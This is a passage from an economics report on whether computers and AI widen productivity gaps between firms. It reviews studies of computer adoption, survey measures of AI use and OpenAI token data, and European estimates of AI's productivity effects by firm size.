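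Copying can't account for all of that. Some firms are at the bottom because they had a bad year, and they recover without learning anything. In the same data, productivity at the typical frontier firm fell the following year, as one would expect if some firms were there by luck. The estimates also leave out laggards that closed. But there is other evidence of learning: *Technological Catch-up and the Role of Multinationals* (Griffith, Redding and Simpson, 2006) found that British establishments grew faster in industries where the leaders had become more productive.

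Catch-up was slower in industries that relied more on digital technology, which is harder to reconcile with this view. Berlingieri and colleagues estimated a catch-up rate for TFP of 0.17 in less digital industries and 0.09 in digital ones. Catch-up was also slower where firms bought more computing services from outside, although that difference was smaller and may disappear after accounting for other kinds of digital investment. The researchers think laggards lacked absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise useful outside knowledge and apply it.

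Proponents reasonably reply that AI may supply some of that capacity, for example by explaining a competitor's method to a manager. Firm-level studies that group AI users by their distance from the productivity frontier are the natural way to test this.

### Staff who change employers

Know-how also moves when people change jobs. Prasanna Tambe and Lorin Hitt estimated in 2014 that firms hiring experienced computing staff from companies that had invested heavily in computing captured gains worth 20 to 30% of the return those companies had earned on their own investment. In *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), Wang, Feng and Sun looked for the same effect with AI staff at 3,502 US public companies from 2010 to 2023.

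One study scored each company by the average share of staff who worked on AI at the firms it hired its AI workers from. A company that took six of its ten AI hires from a firm where 2% of staff worked on AI, and four from a firm where 0.5% did, would score 1.4%. Companies with twice the score had roughly a third of one percent more sales for the same inputs. That is a small difference, but AI staff were only about 0.2% of all workers.

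Better companies may find it easier to hire people from AI-heavy firms. To account for this, the researchers used differences in how strictly states enforce non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining competitors, and found a similar effect. They also found that the benefit came mainly from hiring out of "flat" organisations, which have few layers of management. However, they measured flatness as the number of employees divided by the number of layers, and allowed at most 12 layers. A firm with 60,000 staff and 12 layers therefore scores 5,000, while one with 60 staff and three layers scores 20. The finding may mostly mean that hiring from very large firms brings the largest benefit.

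That would help lagging firms if they could hire such people, but most can't. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, traced job moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. Among firms that hired any AI staff from other firms, the top tenth's share of those hires rose from 55.8% in 2010 to 73.0% in 2022. Hiring for other jobs was even more concentrated, at around 83%, but hardly changed.

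Firms move in and out of the leading group more than those shares suggest. In the United States, about 27% of the best-connected tenth of firms in the AI hiring network dropped out of that tenth in an average year, compared with under 10% in the network for other staff. Entry was also more common in the AI network, though only 3.6% of firms outside the top tenth joined it in an average year.

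## What happened to productivity gaps when computers spread

Economists have had decades to follow the effects of computers, so they can use them to test both views. If the widening view is right, gaps between firms should have grown as computers arrived, and grown most in the industries that used them most. If the narrowing view is right, laggards should have caught up once any firm could buy a computer and software. The test has to cover a long period. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990 that American factories took about forty years after the first central power stations, in the early 1880s, to get large productivity gains from electric motors.

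### Computers in American factories

Dunne, Foster and colleagues (2000), in *Wage and Productivity Dispersion in U.S. Manufacturing*, followed US factories from 1977 to 1992. In 1977, 10.2% of the plants in their sample bought computing equipment. In 1992, 61.9% did, and the buyers' average spending had risen from $96 to $1,080 per worker. The economists compared output per hour at plants that spent heavily on computers and plants that spent little, allowing for industry, region, size and other capital.

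In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of the logarithm of output per hour across the sample. The computer premium is the extra output per hour associated with an increase in computer spending per worker equal to that year's average. The last column shows how much of the variation in output per hour is associated with computer spending when it is the only variable in the calculation.

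| Year | Spread | Computer premium | Variation that goes with computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 0.75 | −0.2% | 2.0% |
| 1982 | 0.71 | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| 1987 | 0.73 | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| 1992 | 0.77 | 2.1% | 6.4% |

The productivity premium linked to computer spending rose from about zero to 2%, but differences between plants could be much larger because spending was very uneven. In 1992 the standard deviation of spending was almost five times the average, so a plant one standard deviation above the average would have produced roughly 10% more per hour than the average plant.

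The spread itself changed much less. If the logarithms of productivity followed a bell curve, the 90/10 ratio rose by about 5% between 1977 and 1992, and by about 17% from its low in 1982, a recession year. Dunne and colleagues call the increase substantial, which is fair for 1982 to 1992 but too strong for the whole period.

A gap like this can widen in two ways. Differences in computer spending between plants can grow, or the same difference in spending can be associated with a larger difference in productivity than before. Dunne and colleagues found that the second change mattered more. Larger productivity differences between plants with given characteristics, including computer spending and capital, accounted for almost 70% of the rise in the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Changes in the characteristics slightly narrowed the gap. The journal version, *Wage and Productivity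 Dispersion in United States Manufacturing* (2004), put more weight on the first change and attributed a significant fraction of the increase to changes in how computer investment was distributed across plants.

Either reading is consistent with computers widening the productivity gap, but neither shows that they caused it. The premium could have grown because computers became more useful, or because by 1992 the best-run plants were buying the most computers. Computer spending also accounted for only a small part of the productivity differences between plants, as the last column shows.

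Comparing industries gives less support to the view that computers widened productivity gaps. Dunne and colleagues calculated how much each industry's gap should have changed given its plants' computer spending, and found almost no correlation with the actual changes. The same calculation using all types of capital accounted for about a fifth of the changes. However, the data cover only manufacturing and end before the internet and the large software systems of the 1990s.

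### Why buying a computer was not enough

The premium may have grown partly because firms were learning to organise work around computers. In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) used detailed data on US firms and found that computers, reorganised work and new products were complements, meaning each was worth more to a firm that had the others. The reorganisation gave frontline workers broader jobs and more decisions to make, and relied more on self-managing teams. Firms that used more computers or reorganised work in this way also tended to have more skilled staff.

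For example, a factory that gives its machinists live inventory figures gains little if they still need a supervisor's permission to change the production schedule. A competitor that buys the same system and lets its machinists change the schedule themselves may gain a great deal.

In Rock's breakdown, computing equipment and software account for only about 10% of the cost of computerising a firm's work, complementary technology for 15% and organisational change for 75%. Halving the price of the equipment and software would therefore cut the total cost by only about 5%. This may be why the collapse in computer prices did so little to help lagging firms catch up.

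A firm that knows what a competitor has done still has to bear the cost of doing it. Brookings' *Digital capital* compares this knowledge to the blueprints of a rival's factory, which don't let a firm produce anything until it has built its own.

The best evidence that management made the difference comes from company takeovers. After 1995, productivity growth accelerated in the US but not in Europe, especially in industries that used information technology (IT) heavily. *Americans do IT better*, by Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, compared American and other multinationals in Europe. The American-owned establishments got more output from their IT, particularly in the industries that had driven the US acceleration. European establishments' IT became more productive after American multinationals took them over, but not after multinationals from other countries did.

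Bloom and colleagues linked these data to a survey of management practices and traced most of the American advantage to tougher "people management". Since the establishments were all in Europe, differences in national regulation or workforce can't easily explain the result. American firms may have bought establishments that were ready to improve, but other multinationals presumably wanted those too.

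This evidence partly supports both views. Firms with similar computers got very different results, as the widening view predicts, and weak firms couldn't simply buy what they lacked from a supplier. But an establishment could acquire it from a new owner, so lagging establishments could still improve.

### Copying processes and losing the lead

Changes in software in the mid-1990s could have helped either leading or lagging firms. Until the German company SAP released R/3, an enterprise resource planning system, in 1992, firms that wanted integrated systems had to write their own. Other vendors soon sold similar products. Brynjolfsson, McAfee and colleagues (2007), in *Scale without Mass*, argue that this "enterprise software" let a firm copy a better process almost exactly across all its sites.

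One example is the pharmacy chain CVS, which found in 2002 that 17% of prescriptions ran into problems during the insurance check. Staff did the check after the customer had left, although most of the problems were simple, such as a wrong date of birth. CVS rewrote its software so that the check took place when the customer handed in the prescription, and made this change in more than 4,000 shops within a year.

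Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the effect on competition with a model of two chains that each have a branch in every city. In each city, the branch with lower costs wins all the customers. If neither chain can copy its best branch reliably, each wins some cities. If both can copy perfectly, the chain with the single cheapest branch wins everywhere, until its rival finds a cheaper process and takes every city. Easier copying therefore makes an industry more concentrated and less stable, so a leader gains more from being ahead but is more likely to lose its place.

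They tested this on listed companies in 61 US industries from 1987 to 2004. To measure turbulence, they counted how many places firms moved each year in their industry's sales ranking. After 1996 the average firm moved about 0.7 to 1.2 more places a year than before, and the increase was larger in industries that relied more on IT. Concentration, measured by adding up the squares of firms' market shares, grew 3.5 to 4.7 percentage points a year faster after 1996.

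The link between IT and concentration is less certain. Concentration rose faster in IT-heavy industries than in others after 1996, but only when the researchers gave more weight to industries with more employees. They also say they can't establish which way the causation runs. Firms in an unstable industry might buy more IT because their position is under threat.

Later work on census data makes a causal effect more likely. *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* covers about 5,000 US firms and finds that investment in IT raised sales and market concentration, but had smaller and less clear effects on employment. Larger firms benefited more because they could repeat a process across more establishments and markets. Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues show in *IT, Firm Size, and Concentration* that between 1977 and 2013 the share of jobs held by the top tenth of firms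 grew by about 23% in retail and 19% in wholesale, where IT spending rose quickly. In manufacturing, the average firm got smaller.

Concentration and turbulence are different from productivity gaps, and turbulence in particular doesn't fit the idea of permanent leaders. For example, the stockbroker Merrill Lynch fell behind Charles Schwab in online trading and then recovered. In January 1998 Schwab offered all its customers online trades for $29.95, and by December its market value exceeded Merrill's, although Merrill managed nearly three times as many client assets. Schwab's chief executive predicted that Merrill would never put technology at the core of its business. Merrill launched its own $29.95 online trades in June 1999, combined them with research and advice that Schwab couldn't match, and changed how it rewarded many of its staff. By October 2005 it was worth almost four times as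 much as Schwab. But Merrill was a large, well-funded firm, so its recovery is poor evidence about weak firms.

### Frontier firms after 2001

The strongest evidence that gaps widened comes from the following decade. *The Best versus the Rest* (Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, 2019) used company accounts from 24 OECD countries. It compared the frontier, defined as the most productive 5% of firms in each industry across all these countries, with all other firms.

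From 2001 to 2013, labour productivity in manufacturing grew by 2.8 log points a year at frontier firms and 0.6 at other firms. One log point is roughly 1%. In services, it grew by 3.6 log points a year at frontier firms and 0.4 at the rest. Over twelve years at those rates, the ratio of frontier firms' productivity to that of other firms rises by about 30% in manufacturing and 47% in services.

Extra machinery doesn't mainly explain the widening gap, because the pattern was similar for total factor productivity (TFP), which accounts for capital. The TFP gap grew about one percentage point a year faster in services than in manufacturing, and another three points faster in data services, the category that includes Google. Frontier firms also gained market share, although their workforces grew at about the same rate as other firms'. This is consistent with software letting firms sell more without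 hiring in proportion.

Andrews and colleagues also estimated that the rate at which firms caught up to the frontier fell by almost 30% between the late 1990s and 2010–2014, mostly before the financial crisis. In the earlier example, the frontier grew by 2% a year, laggards closed 10% of the gap annually, and the frontier's lead settled at 22%. If the catch-up rate drops by 30%, so that laggards close only 7% of the gap each year, the lead settles at 33%. Slower catch-up could therefore widen the gap considerably even if the leaders never sped up.

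The narrowing view would predict the opposite for a period when computers were getting cheaper and software easier to buy. The rate also fell as enterprise software and the internet were spreading. But many other things changed in those years, so timing alone can't identify the cause.

Digital capital, the assets that firms build up around their computers, followed a similar pattern. Tambe and colleagues divided US firms into four groups by market value and found that digital capital barely grew in the bottom two from 1990 to 2016. Most of the growth was in the top tenth of firms. Their main sample leaves out Google, Amazon and Facebook, which didn't exist when the sample began, so new technology companies alone don't explain the concentration.

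The delay before digital capital pays off also appeared in comparisons over longer periods. The estimated effect of digital capital on productivity rose from 0.005 for changes over one year to 0.026 for changes over ten. An effect of 0.026 means that a firm with 10% more digital capital produced about 0.26% more.

### Doubts about the divergence

The growing gap between the frontier and the rest might partly reflect how economists measure it. Andrews and colleagues define the frontier as the top 5% of firms in each year, so its members can change. If productivity became more erratic, the top 5% in any year would look further ahead, even if no firm was pulling away for good. The gap still grew when they used three-year averages to reduce the effect of lucky years.

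Rising prices are another possible explanation for the gap, because company accounts record revenue, not quantities. Andrews and colleagues estimated each firm's markup, the amount by which its price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit, and corrected for it. The correction made little difference in manufacturing. In services, growing markups at frontier firms accounted for less than a third of the divergence, and most of that effect disappeared after the financial crisis. Markups are hard to estimate from company accounts, so the correction is approximate, but it would have to be badly wrong for markups to explain the whole gap.

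Unrecorded investment, the cause of the J-curve, is harder to rule out. Company accounts include some software and research, but leave out most spending on training staff and reorganising work. If frontier firms spend more on these than other firms do, they would still be pulling ahead, but because they invest more rather than because they use the same inputs better.

The data also exclude firms with 20 employees or fewer, and the US records mostly cover publicly listed companies. Many American laggards are therefore missing, so the results are more reliable for Europe than for the United States.

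Even if the divergence is real, computers may not have caused it. Andrews and colleagues found that the TFP gap grew more in industries where governments had done least to open markets to competition. They also found that young firms made up a shrinking share of businesses, and that firms with persistently weak profits had become more likely to survive. If weak firms face less pressure to improve or close, the gap can widen without any new technology. *The Best versus the Rest*, in an earlier version with the same title, suggests that the cost of moving to an economy based on ideas may also have risen for laggards.

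The pattern is weak in some industries. Tambe and colleagues found that the growing concentration of digital capital came mostly from one broad group of industries covering information, finance, insurance, real estate and professional services. Concentration hardly changed in manufacturing, in trade and transport, or in construction and utilities. This fits the results for US factories, where computer spending did not predict which industries' gaps would grow.

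Van Ark (2026), in *Rewiring Europe's Productivity Framework*, describes a divide between leading and lagging European firms that continues to grow, and blames weak competition, financing problems for young firms, and difficulty in adopting technologies that depend on skills. Europe's leading firms have also fallen behind the global frontier, so comparing a lagging firm only with the best firms in its own country can understate how far behind it is.

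On balance, the history supports the view that technology widens productivity gaps between firms, chiefly in services that depend heavily on digital technology. Regulation and weak competition probably account for some of the divergence, and computers did little to separate one manufacturing industry from another. The most useful finding for AI may be that management and reorganised work matter, which suggests that lagging firms would need both as well as the technology.

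### Did latecomers rush?

These studies measure productivity, sales and spending, so they can't show whether firms that fell behind were less careful when they installed their systems. The evidence on haste comes mostly from individual failures, where researchers can examine both how the firm went about the project and whether it was behind.

By the late 1990s the discount retailer Kmart was less efficient than Wal-Mart, whose systems sent sales and stock data from every shop to headquarters. Kmart's forecasting was poor and its shelves were often short of goods. In October 2000, after earlier large IT projects had stumbled, Kmart announced a $1.7 billion overhaul of its technology and physical infrastructure, and set out to adopt many of Wal-Mart's processes. A year later it wrote off two distribution centres and $130 million of related IT assets and announced a new $600 million plan. It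 filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, after four chief information officers in five years.

Kmart looks like a lagging firm that gambled on catching up, but spending a lot on a plan that fails isn't necessarily careless. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the case to show how hard it is to copy a rival, and they don't report how Kmart tested its new systems. Kmart was also in a price war with Wal-Mart that it couldn't afford. Still, it changed the person in charge almost every year, which makes careful work difficult.

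FoxMeyer, a US drug wholesaler with annual sales of about $5 billion, is a less clear example. It was smaller than the industry's leaders and competition had squeezed its profits, so it may have been trying to catch up in size or cost, but it was one of the first firms to use SAP's R/3 software. It began installing R/3 in 1993, a year after its release, along with a new automated warehouse. Managers had already priced new contracts on the assumption that the system would cut costs, but the software could handle only a small fraction of the orders that the old mainframe had processed each night. FoxMeyer went bankrupt in 1996, after also losing a major customer.

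The chocolate maker Hershey, a market leader, took the clearest shortcut. Its consultants advised taking four years to install its new systems, but managers allowed two and a half, partly to replace the old software before the year 2000, when many older programs were expected to fail. In July 1999, just before its busiest season, Hershey switched on several major systems at once. It could not deliver about $100 million of sweets for Halloween, and its profit for the quarter fell by 19%. A staged rollout would have limited the damage. Hershey rushed because of a deadline, which can affect a firm in any position, and nothing suggests that it was trying to catch up with a rival.

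These cases are famous because they went badly, so they don't show how common such failures were or whether lagging firms had more of them. Answering those questions requires a large group of firms that includes the successes. In a 2007 study of 186 announcements of enterprise resource planning projects, Kevin Hendricks, Vinod Singhal and Jeff Stratman found some improvement in profitability, especially among early adopters, but none in share prices.

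Late adopters might have gained less because they were in a hurry. But early adopters may have been better run to begin with, or may have had time to profit from the software before competitors installed it too. Managers of later projects could even have been more careful, since they had seen others fail. Profit figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Firms that adopted late also weren't necessarily less productive.

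### IT spending and volatile earnings

If firms often install computer systems badly, the damage should show up in their profits. Kevin Kobelsky, Starling Hunter and Vernon Richardson tested this in 2008 and found that firms that invested more in IT later had more volatile earnings. The strength of the link depended on a firm's size, its sales growth, and whether it operated in unrelated lines of business.

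Suppose two firms each earn an average of $10 million a year. One earns between $9 million and $11 million every year, while the other earns $4 million in some years and $16 million in others. The second firm's earnings could be more volatile because of a badly tested system, or because of an ambitious project that pays off in some years and not others. Firms in unstable industries may also buy more IT, which would link IT spending to volatile earnings even if no projects failed.

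Investors seem to treat the risk of IT as a normal cost. Sanjeev Dewan, Charles Shi and Vijay Gurbaxani estimated in 2007 that about 30% of the gross return on IT investment was compensation for its risk. A company can take this risk carefully by testing a new system before relying on it and keeping the old one running in case it fails.

Neither study ranked firms by their distance from the productivity frontier. Sales growth comes closest to showing which firms were losing ground, but even the most productive firm in an industry can grow slowly if its market is shrinking. Testing whether lagging firms were more reckless would require comparing how they and leading firms ran similar projects, including what they did when tests failed.

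## Which firms use AI, and how much

How firms used computers mattered more than which firms bought them, so this report separates AI adoption (whether a firm uses AI at all) from depth of use (how much of its work runs through AI). Published adoption rates for 2025 and 2026 range from under a fifth of firms to nearly nine in ten, mostly because researchers count different things.

### How the question changes the answer

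The main US figures come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses. From September 2023 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. In November 2025 it began asking about AI in any business function. A baker who used a chatbot only to write advertisements should have answered no to the first question and yes to the second. The share of businesses reporting AI use rose from 10% in late October 2025, according to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, to 17.3% in early November, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Actual use can't have grown that much in a few weeks, so nearly all of the jump came from the new wording.

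The new wording also changed how far apart industries appeared to be. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that measured AI use rose by 10.6 percentage points (47%) in professional services and by 7.5 points (159%) in manufacturing. This implies that professional services went from about 23% to 33%, and manufacturing from about 5% to 12%. The rate in professional services was almost five times the rate in manufacturing before the change, and less than three times afterward.

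Rates also depend on whether researchers count firms or workers. In the table, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) gives the employment-weighted Census rate, and Allen gives the other US survey rates. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, a European Central Bank paper by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, gives the euro-area rate. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the payment rate.

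| Who counts | What counts as use | Date | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, equally weighted | AI in any business function | Late 2025 | 18% |
| US firms, weighted by employment | AI in any business function | Late 2025 | 32% |
| US workers | Generative AI at work | Nov 2025 | 41% |
| US firms, weighted by employment, with executives answering | Any AI | Nov 2025 | 78% |
| Euro-area firms, weighted by economic importance | Any AI, including pilots | Dec 2025 | 70% |
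| US customers of the payments company Ramp | Paying for an AI product | Sept 2026 | 55.9% |

Allen attributes most of the variation between surveys to which firms they reach and how they count them. Under 1% of US firms have 250 or more employees, but those firms employ 56% of the workforce. Weighting by employment therefore raises the Census rate of AI use, but only from 18% to 32%, which is still 46 points below the rate in the survey of executives. Allen also raises the possibility that some of the remaining gap comes from executives who feel pressure to report AI use. The Census figure is weakened by a low response rate, since only about 10% of the businesses the bureau asked responded.

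The Ramp figure covers businesses that use Ramp's corporate cards and bill payments, although FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes it as showing that more than half of all businesses use AI. Firms that choose a young financial technology company may also be readier to try AI. By the Census measure, 24.6% of US businesses were using AI at about that time.

### Size, age, industry and past performance

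Larger firms are more likely to use AI in almost every survey. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six Census surveys up to the 22 October release and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 33.5% of those with 100 to 249, 27.9% of those with 50 to 99, and 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* reports a rate of roughly a fifth at the smallest firms in August. Allen notes that the smallest firms use AI more than their size would suggest, perhaps because many of them are young.

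Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026), in *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, studied 15 OECD countries and found that adoption was higher among larger firms even after allowing for sector. Ferrando and colleagues report that the difference averaged 20 percentage points.

Larger firms are more likely to count as AI users partly because they have more workers. A firm counts as a user if anyone in the business uses AI for a qualifying purpose. If every worker had a 5% chance of using it, independently of colleagues, a firm with five employees would have a 23% chance of containing a user, and a firm with 50 would have a 92% chance.

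A firm's age matters more for how much it uses AI than for whether it uses it. In the euro area, 15% of firms up to five years old reported significant use of AI, compared with 7 to 9% of older firms. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that firms founded around the release of ChatGPT built AI into their work from the start. But young firms made up 3% of a sample of about 5,000, so the 15% may represent about two dozen firms.

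AI use varies widely by industry. In May 2026, 39.7% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Whether AI widens productivity gaps within an industry depends partly on whether its adopters were already ahead. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found that AI use was higher at more productive firms. Calvino and colleagues also found that adopters tend to be more productive, but attributed part of the difference to skills and earlier digital investment.

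*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) matched customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large workplaces, to listed US companies' financial accounts from before adoption. The five researchers are OpenAI staff or paid contractors. A firm with 2.7 times as much revenue per employee as another was 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to adopt the following year, after allowing for size and industry. A firm with 2.7 times as many employees was 1.3 to 1.9 points more likely. The researchers included only a random sample of adopters, to avoid revealing how many customers OpenAI has, so the true differences are probably larger. The comparison still suggests that size predicts adoption better than revenue per employee does.

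Firms that had spent more per employee on selling, management and administration by 2021 were also more likely to adopt AI. Economists use this spending as a rough measure of investment in organisation, so the result fits the view that complementary investment prepares firms to benefit from AI. But outside technology and research-heavy industries, the estimate was half as large and not statistically significant.

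### Depth of use

Most firms that use AI use it for only a few things. In the Census data, 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions, and sales and marketing was the most common. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In the euro area, 70% of firms used AI, but almost half of those used it only rarely or in pilot projects, and 7% of all firms called their use significant. Firms may have very different standards for what counts as significant.

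*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* tries to measure AI adoption by one standard across about 500 of the largest listed US companies. The researchers used the companies' annual regulatory filings, known as 10-Ks, because the law forbids misleading statements in them. They extracted the paragraphs that mention AI and had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, grade each company from 1 to 5. A 3 means the company has put AI into particular products or processes. A 4 means it uses AI in production and expects a financial result, and a 5 means AI is central to its strategy and runs through its operations. For 2024, the insurer Everest received a 1 because its report mentioned AI only as a source of new regulation, FedEx received a 4, and Meta received a 5.

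In 2025, 11% of the companies had reached this deepest level and another 10% scored a 4. In 2022, the two groups together made up 5%. Technology companies accounted for two-thirds of them. Among software and services firms, 70% scored a 5. No bank did, and 85% of banks scored a 3.

Companies with higher grades did not consistently earn more revenue per employee, and the study found no significant link between adoption and this measure of productivity. Among technology companies, the average net profit margin was 14.4% for those graded 1, 12.4% for those graded 3 and 17.4% for those graded 5. This pattern resembles the J-curve, but the averages come from different companies, so they don't show that any one company's margin fell and then recovered.

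The grades have two weaknesses as a measure of how deeply companies use AI. A company can score highly for selling AI as well as for working with it, and much of the passage that earned Meta its 5 is about AI that ranks posts and helps advertisers. The researchers also checked their grades against other data only by industry, where the correlation was 0.76 with the Census survey and 0.87 with Ramp's payments in 2025. These correlations support the ranking of industries but are little evidence that the grades correctly rank two companies in the same industry, such as two banks, which a study of productivity gaps between firms would need.

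### OpenAI's heaviest users

OpenAI can observe depth of use directly because its systems record how much text its models produce for each customer. It measures this text in tokens, which are often a short word or part of one. OpenAI calls its heaviest users "frontier firms", ranking them by AI use, not productivity. It has published four ratios comparing these firms with typical customers, two in *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* and two in *Enterprise signals*.

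| Date | Heaviest users | Measure | Multiple of typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 95th percentile | Tokens per worker | 2 |
| About April 2026 | 95th percentile | Tokens per worker | 3.5 |
| January 2026 | Top 10% | Output tokens per active user | 2.6 |
| June 2026 | Top 10% | Output tokens per active user | 8.3 |

The ratios, in date order, are 2, 2.6, 3.5 and 8.3, but they do not form one accelerating series because the first and third use a different definition from the second and fourth. The most extreme customers can pull the average of the top tenth far up, but they don't affect the 95th percentile, which is a single point in the ranking.

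Which firm looks more advanced can depend on whether tokens are counted per employee or per active user. Suppose two firms have 1,000 employees each. At one, 100 people use AI and generate 50,000 tokens each in a week. At the other, 800 people use it and generate 20,000 each. The first firm generates 2.5 times as many tokens per active user, but the second generates 3.2 times as many per employee.

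The ratio rose within each pair, where both figures use the same definition. For the later pair, OpenAI ranks its customers again every month, so the top tenth in June may not be the same firms as in January. In June the ratio was 11.7 in information and technology and 5.3 in manufacturing. Typical firms' token use also grew between 1.9 and 2.8 times over the past year, depending on the industry.

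Much of the recent increase may reflect a change in the kind of AI firms use. By June, 64% of the tokens that OpenAI's enterprise customers generated came from Codex, its agent, which can carry out a long series of steps on its own. According to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), agents typically produce more text because their tasks are longer. For example, an employee who sends 20 chat messages a day and gets 500-token replies generates 10,000 tokens. If the employee also gives an agent one 20,000-token task, the total triples, but the task may save only an hour.

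Tokens are also a cost to the firm, and using more of them doesn't necessarily mean producing more. An agent that rewrites a program ten times before it works uses far more tokens than one that gets it right the first time, but the customer gets the same program. Profit also depends on what the firm can charge for the work and what it pays for the tokens. OpenAI acknowledges that tokens are an imperfect measure of business value, but it also sells them, so it has a reason to present heavy use as the mark of a leading firm.

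### Large and small firms

There is limited evidence that small firms are catching up with large firms in adopting AI, as one could expect now that anyone can buy it, and little evidence that large firms are pulling ahead in how deeply they use it.

From December 2025 to May 2026, AI use rose among US firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones, so the gap in adoption grew. The gap may have narrowed since. The share of all US firms using AI rose from 19.8% in May to 24.6% in early October. Firms with 50 or more employees are only about 5% of all firms, so even a ten-point rise in their rate would add only half a point to the national rate. Firms with fewer than 50 employees must therefore account for nearly all of the increase, and their rate probably rose by about a quarter. The rate at firms with 250 or more employees rose by roughly a tenth, from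 37% in spring to an average of 40.7% in the surveys up to October.

Larger firms don't clearly use AI more intensively. Among the listed companies that Chatterji and colleagues studied, a company with 2.7 times as many staff generated roughly half as many tokens per employee. Messages per active user hardly varied with size, so larger companies seem to have a smaller share of their staff using ChatGPT. Even the smaller companies in this comparison are large by ordinary standards, so we can conclude little from it about a shop with six employees.

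In the euro area, 7 to 8% of firms in every size class reported significant use of AI. The share using AI at all was 60% among firms with fewer than ten employees and 87% among large firms. Significant users therefore made up about one in eight of the smallest firms that used AI and one in twelve of the large ones. This may be why an ECB blog post describes intensive use as relatively more common among small firms.

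The growing gap in depth of use is between the heaviest users and typical ones, and OpenAI finds it at companies of all sizes. This gap would widen productivity differences between firms only if the heaviest users were already more productive or gained more from the extra use. The evidence that they were already more productive is weak. Chatterji and colleagues found that the heaviest users tended to have higher revenue per employee. But once they accounted for size, industry and capital, their estimates were too imprecise to show whether firms with higher revenue per employee went on to use ChatGPT more.

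## Whether leading firms gain more from AI

Most studies of how much firms gain from AI compare large firms with small ones, because almost every dataset records firm size. Only a few sort firms by their distance from the productivity frontier. Much of the data also predates generative AI, when businesses typically used AI to forecast demand or flag suspicious payments.

### Large and small firms in Europe

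Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, combined company accounts with an annual European Investment Bank survey of about 12,000 firms in the EU and 800 in the US. Their data run from 2019 to 2024, so they cover years before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The survey's AI category was "big data analytics and artificial intelligence", which included machine learning and software that automates repetitive clerical steps, so a firm could count as an AI user without having anything like a chatbot.

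Firms that used AI had about 16% more revenue per employee than other firms of similar size and age in the same country, industry and year. Also accounting for investment, profits, debt and total assets reduced the lead to 2.8%, so most of the original lead came from other differences between the firms.

To deal with the selection that might remain, the economists matched each EU firm with the five most similar US firms in the same industry and size class. They judged similarity by investment per employee, whether the firm had issued bonds or shares, whether it had introduced new products or processes, and whether it tracked its performance with a formal monitoring system. If most of the five US firms used AI, they treated the EU firm as an adopter, whether or not it actually used AI. Estimated this way, AI raised revenue per employee by 4.1%. The standard error was 1.9 percentage points,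 so effects from about 0.4% to 8% fit the data.

This method removes less selection than it seems to. The matching depends on how well a European firm is run, even though American firms' decisions don't. Two European firms of the same size and industry get different predictions mainly because one innovates more, raises money more easily or monitors itself more closely. Those traits probably raise productivity without any AI, and the final comparison doesn't account for them, so part of the 4% may be the effect of good management.

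Aldasoro and colleagues repeated the analysis for four size groups. The last column of the table gives the 95% confidence interval, calculated from their standard errors.

| Employees | Estimated effect on revenue per employee | Range that fits the data |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | −5.9% | −19% to 7% |
| 10–49 | −4.1% | −13% to 5% |
| 50–249 | 4.0% | −1% to 9% |
| 250 or more | 7.9% | 3% to 13% |

Only the largest firms clearly gained. The 12-point difference between them and firms with 10 to 49 employees is probably too big to be due to chance, but the difference between large and medium-sized firms could be due to chance.

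If the leader in the earlier example is a large firm that gains 8% from AI and the laggard is a small one that gains nothing, the productivity ratio rises from 1.92 to 2.07. But only 45% of large firms used AI when the economists weighted firms by the value they add, so the average large firm would gain about 3.6% and the ratio would rise to just 1.99.

Size is also an unreliable guide to productivity. Dhawan found that small US firms were significantly more productive than large ones between 1970 and 1989 (cited in Kopka and Fornahl, 2023, *Artificial intelligence and firm growth*). A finding that large firms gain more from AI is therefore evidence of widening productivity gaps only in industries where large firms are also the most productive.

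The European data give some support to the idea that complementary investment matters. The estimated effect of AI rose by 2.4 percentage points when a firm spent an extra 1% of its total assets on software and data, and by 5.9 points when it spent that much on training. For a firm with assets of €10 million, spending another €100,000 on training would raise the estimated effect from about 3.5% to 9.4%. Spending on reorganising the business, which the widening view treats as the main cost, made no clear difference, but firms may record little of that work as investment because most of it is staff time.

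### What American executives report

In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked 734 US financial executives to estimate how much AI had changed their firm's revenue and employment in 2025, and how much it would change them in 2026. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026. Subtracting the estimated change in employment from the estimated change in revenue gives an implied change in revenue per worker, which averaged 0.6% for 2025 and 1.8% for 2026. Most of the firms' AI spending went on subscriptions, services and training, so these figures probably describe generative AI better than the European ones do.

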